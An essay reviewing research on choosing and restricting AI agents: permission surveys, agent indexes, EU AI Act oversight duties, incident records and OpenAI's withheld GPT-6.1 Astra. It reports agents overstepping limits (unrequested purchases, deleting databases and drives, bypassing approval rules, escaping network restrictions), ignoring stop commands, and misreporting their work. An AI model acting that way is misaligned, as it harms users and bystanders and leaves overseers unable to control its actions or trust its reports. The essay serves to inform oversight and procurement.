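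The city responded by publishing an overview of more than 30 models with simple ratings. It covers factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model ranked first on every measure, and higher-quality models generally cost more and used more energy.

The choice of criteria depended on whom the city asked. Seven in-house experts filled in a questionnaire, and six of them gave inclusion the highest possible rating. When 429 users of the city's internal chatbot answered similar questions, they put quality and factuality far ahead and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower. The experts and the users could easily have picked different models from the same table. Samson and colleagues used the users' answers mostly to check that nothing crucial was missing, and they recommend giving users more weight next time.

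The experts would accept a model that failed to answer if it was honest about its limits. The questionnaire listed safety among its ten values, but safety is not one of the six criteria in the overview. This omission may be tolerable for a chatbot whose drafts a civil servant reads before sending. A city buying agents would also need criteria such as which actions an agent can take and whether staff can interrupt it.

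Side-by-side trials can reveal differences that a general rating would miss. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several models the same checklist for analysing policy documents. On a rule about exports of advanced AI, ChatGPT and Claude picked out the cybersecurity and audit provisions, while Grok treated it almost entirely as an export control. Across the bills in the study, Grok put an average of more than 70% of its weight on a single theme. The researchers can't say what causes the difference, and an update could remove it. They want agencies to test models' behaviour before buying and to record which version they used, but the article doesn't show that agencies run such trials.

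### Restricting an agent instead of replacing it

Across these studies, people who worry about what an agent might do tend to limit it, and few describe switching to a different one. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Six let the agent read but not change anything. One of those agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems, then writes a report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, and one of those teams merged the agent's code only after automatic checks.

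Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found the same preference among individual users. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

| Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant access with a clear boundary | 81.3% |
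| More likely to grant access if they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56.1% |

More people cited the limits around an agent than cited trust in the agent or its maker. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive while working in a confined environment, kept backups and preferred to carry out any justified deletion by hand. The refusals in the last two rows can also help people choose an agent, since more than half of these people would not accept one that needs administrator access to do its job.

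Limiting how many steps an agent takes between reviews can help more than choosing a better agent. Suppose an agent has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake at each step. It has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, and an agent with half the error rate has a 61% chance. If the designer keeps the first agent but stops it for review every ten steps, it has an 82% chance of reaching each review without a new mistake. This only helps if the reviewer catches the errors, and a 50-step job now needs five reviews.

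Restricting an agent has other advantages. The team controls the restrictions, but it can't change how a closed model behaves. The restrictions also still work if the team switches models, since no agent can delete a database it can only read. And the team doesn't have to discover every way the agent might fail, as it would if it relied on choosing a safe one.

A read-only agent can still cause harm when people act on its reports. For example, an engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may shut down a healthy server. Access rules can also fail. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

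Limits that users set or approve themselves seem particularly weak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a professional software background wrote standing rules for a simulated agent, covering actions such as spending and deleting. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, these rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. For most kinds of action, people had set the rule to "ask", so they had to decide later, when they were busy. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through. According to a figure Salerno and colleagues also cite, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts.

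A designer who restricts what agents can do still has to choose among them, but should compare different things. Among agents that can only write reports, the important differences are in what they leave out or get wrong, and the agent that was best with full access may not write the best reports.

It is also uncertain how often teams restrict an agent instead of choosing between agents. The interviewed teams seem to have done both, picking the strongest model for its performance and then limiting it for safety. Pan and colleagues found that experimental agents ran for more steps than deployed ones. This could mean that teams tighten the limits before release, or equally that the more ambitious agents are never released.

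### How far self-reports can be trusted

Interviews are good at uncovering practices and reasons that logs don't record, such as a developer getting an agent from another team, but they can't show that the choices were good. Pan and colleagues report no failure rates for the deployed agents and don't list the candidates that teams turned down. Their main results also exclude agents that never reached a pilot. Among respondents who had evaluated alternatives such as ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent, but many people who preferred the alternative would have had no deployed agent to report on.

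People can also be wrong about their own experience. Of the respondents with deployed agents who gave their reasons for building them, 80% named higher productivity. Yet Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers who believed they were working faster. In their own survey, 73% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the 18 interviewees described partial understanding or none. These were different groups, but a long interview may well reveal gaps in understanding that a tick-box question misses. Similarly, 47.7% of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, but nobody checked whether they did.

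The samples over-represent enthusiasts. Pan and colleagues recruited through agent conferences, an online course and professional networks, and many of their figures date from when the best models were much weaker than today's. Designers may since have loosened the ten-step limits that made sense in 2025. The answers Salerno and colleagues collected in 2026 suggest that designers still prefer limits, but they don't show that the limits are still as tight.

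A team could collect better evidence about its own choice by writing down its shortlist and reasons before deciding, then giving the runner-up the same tasks as the chosen agent without letting it act. After a few months, the team could compare the two agents' failures on real tasks and check whether its reasons were right. This works best for short tasks, because an agent that can't act never has to deal with the consequences of its first step.

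## Public records: documentation, incidents and withheld releases

A designer needs access to both the chosen agent and a runner-up to test them side by side. Before getting that access, the designer has to narrow the options using public information, mostly developers' own documents and reports of agents that went wrong.

### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents, 12 are chat assistants with tools, and five work mainly by operating a browser or device. The index does not include delivery robots.

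For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company, the technical design, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety. They read documentation and watched demos but ran no tests of their own. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections. Only four companies made substantive comments.

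The researchers found no public information for 17% of all the fields, but for 56% of those on safety.

| What the public can find out | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety or trust framework that the developer follows | 15 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
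| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent as well as its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's abilities, risks and test results. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry for test results cites the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on. A designer would still need to check whether those tests used Claude Code's own tools and permissions.

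None of the Index's 45 fields is specifically for an agent's limitations. The closest one covers known incidents and vulnerabilities, and has entries for eight agents. A designer can learn from the Index that HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its platform for building business agents. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, and the Index doesn't show which tasks HubSpot's agents get wrong.

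Developers disclose more about controls, and differences in these controls could determine which agent a designer chooses. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that run on their own: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let people stop all agents at once. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give people no easy way to intervene between the request and the result. Other browser agents wait for approval before they log in or pay.

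How closely people supervise an agent depends on its settings as well as on the product. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a customer record changes can run without approval.

Bystanders get the least information. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms usually leave this disclosure to the customer.

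A gap in the Index doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. A buyer can ask the developer for the missing information, and a refusal would be informative too.

### Has disclosure improved?

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had covered 67 systems a year earlier, with 33 fields for each. Developers appear to have become more open since then:

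| Public information | First Index, end of 2024 | Second Index, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Developer's own safety tests | 5 of 67 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Outside safety tests | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Much of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of agents. Eighteen of the 67 agents in the first Index were academic projects. The second Index included only products with a large following, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer that belonged to certain industry or transparency initiatives. Large AI companies publish the most about safety, so their share of the list affects the percentages. The researchers also changed the questions, leaving only nine fields the same. In each year, developers had published results from their own safety tests for five agents.

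Casper and colleagues chose not to score developers, partly because a company could raise its score through selective disclosure. Designers should be similarly careful about using the Index to rank agents. The Index has information in one safety field for Manus and eight for Claude Code, which shows that Anthropic publishes more but not that its agent is safer.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make disclosure compulsory for some uses. Its special rules for "high-risk" systems cover listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

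Article 13 applies to the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must give instructions to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and security that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that performance, or put health, safety or basic rights at risk
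- how people should oversee the system, and any changes to it that the provider has planned in advance

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and can leave others to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

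These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Articles 13 and 14 will not cover every agent that works among people. A general office assistant is not high-risk by default, but it becomes high-risk if a firm uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, that firm may then become the provider and have to write the instructions itself. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle law, so the two articles don't apply to them directly.

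The instructions for high-risk systems have to describe limitations, so they should fill the biggest gap in the Index. They will be less useful for comparing candidates, because Article 13 doesn't require providers to use the same test. Two sets of instructions could each report 95% accuracy on tasks of very different difficulty. The instructions are also for deployers, and Article 13 gives bystanders no right to see them.

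### What incident records show

Incident reports describe failures of real configurations with people present, which documentation tends to leave out. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incident reports from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which together had 3,754 entries in June 2026.

The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for entries with an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 950 different incidents. After reading the original reports, they dropped 255 that didn't involve a real agent, an actual failure, or a problem between the agent and people.

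They then checked 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two collections. None of the 23 needed a new category.

The collections themselves are far from complete. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

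Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents by autonomy, based on the person's actual role when the failure happened. At *low autonomy*, a person takes part in each step, while at *high autonomy*, the agent leads and the person only delegates, approves or observes. About 65% of incidents were at low autonomy, and many of these involved chatbots or voice assistants that only loosely count as agents.

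They identified 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several:

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
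| The agent goes beyond what the person asked | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| People see the problem but have no time to act | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| People can't undo or repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
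| Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| People become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

The most common kind of incident was an agent going beyond the request. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

Unnoticed errors can spread widely. An agent from Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed over 18,000 user records.

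Cases in which overseers had too little time to act mostly involved highly autonomous agents. A coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. No overseer could have stepped in that quickly, so the only effective protection would have been a token without that permission or a backup out of the agent's reach.

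Having time to intervene doesn't help if the stop command fails. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox while she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and lost more than 200 emails. A designer should therefore test each candidate's stop control during a trial, using the device the overseer will carry.

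An agent can harm someone who has never used it. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

### How much depends on the configuration

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's configuration, not only on the model. In the egg incident, for example, the journalist would have received a list of prices if the same agent had only had permission to report them.

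All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers infer that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of a failure but may not prevent it. For example, a developer can at least try to correct a chatbot's false claim about someone. But when Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, the command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap partly reflects their method, since they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents.

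Approval steps can fail too. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, it inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve any change to the live system. Kiro then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A designer who saw only the written rule would have thought this configuration safe.

The evidence that configuration matters is convincing, but it doesn't show how much the model matters by comparison, because we don't know what a different model would have done with the same request and permissions. A more cautious model might have asked before buying the eggs. In AISI's simulation, three OpenAI models given the same task attacked outside software at very different rates. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences between the two autonomy levels may come from newer products.

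As a better test, the researchers propose keeping the model and task fixed, varying the configuration, and recording whether people could see, stop and undo each failure. A designer could do this with two or three configurations of a leading candidate.

### Why incident counts cannot rank agents

The number of recorded incidents depends on more than how often an agent fails. If people give an agent $n$ tasks, it fails at a share $f$ of them, and a share $r$ of those failures reach a public collection, then the number of recorded incidents is

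$$
N = n \times f \times r
$$

The collections supply only $N$. In this invented example, the agent with fewer recorded incidents is 50 times as likely to fail:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents, $N$ | 20 | 5 |
| Tasks, $n$ | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Share of failures recorded, $r$ | 10% | 1% |
| Failures per million tasks | 20 | 1,000 |

The recorded share could easily differ this much. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. A company that catches its agent's mistake internally has little reason to announce it. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about how common each kind of failure is in practice.

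Incidents also vary too much in size for their total to be useful. The dozen eggs count as one incident, as do the 170 apps with a faulty login check. Neither collection records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Even similar incidents are therefore hard to compare fairly.

A single incident proves that a failure is possible, so the records are a good source of questions. For each of the 12 kinds, a designer can ask what a candidate's overseer would see, how long they would have to react, and what they could reverse. A developer that keeps complete logs could also calculate its own failure rate, and a buyer can ask for it.

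### A model that OpenAI withheld

Incident records cover agents already in use, but developers occasionally report a problem before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and other outlets drew on its report.

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

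The details of the tests come from press accounts of the Journal's report. reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* describes two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. None of these articles gives the number of tests, the failure rates or the standard the model had to meet.

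Eight days before this decision, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that the incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Overseers may be slow to stop a problem even when they detect it quickly. In this case, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before it was stopped.

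Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models and, according to reporter.gr, was better at finishing demanding tasks without help. A designer who looked only at completion rates would have seen an upgrade. But an agent that can't open a file, for example, may raise its score by looking for another way in, although the person who locked the file may have meant to keep it out.

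A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next. In early September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, citing a perfect result on the company's own scope test. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, partly because it failed to stay within scope. A buyer whose agent updates automatically would do well to keep the old version until the new one has passed the buyer's own tests.

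The decision is more credible than a favourable claim at a launch, because OpenAI gave up a new product just before its annual developer conference. But it doesn't help designers compare OpenAI with its rivals. A company that has never announced such a decision may have safer models or lower standards, or may be less willing to talk about its failures.

OpenAI did offer another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the shelving, it launched GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers their test scores and prices but not whether they stay within scope. One of the scores measures consistency. OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial-analysis test correctly on all five attempts.

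InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and its "high" level for biology and chemistry, and that the company expanded monitoring and tightened filters. These levels describe how much harm a model's abilities could do, so they don't show whether it stays within its authorised scope. Second-hand reports can also garble results. InfoCity says GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra sevenfold on everyday tasks, whereas IBTimes UK reports that Sol scored higher at about a seventh of the cost.

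OpenAI may not have fully solved the two problems that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports resembles one of them. Before switching from GPT-6 Astra, a buyer could ask OpenAI how all three versions scored on the same tests of scope and honest reporting.
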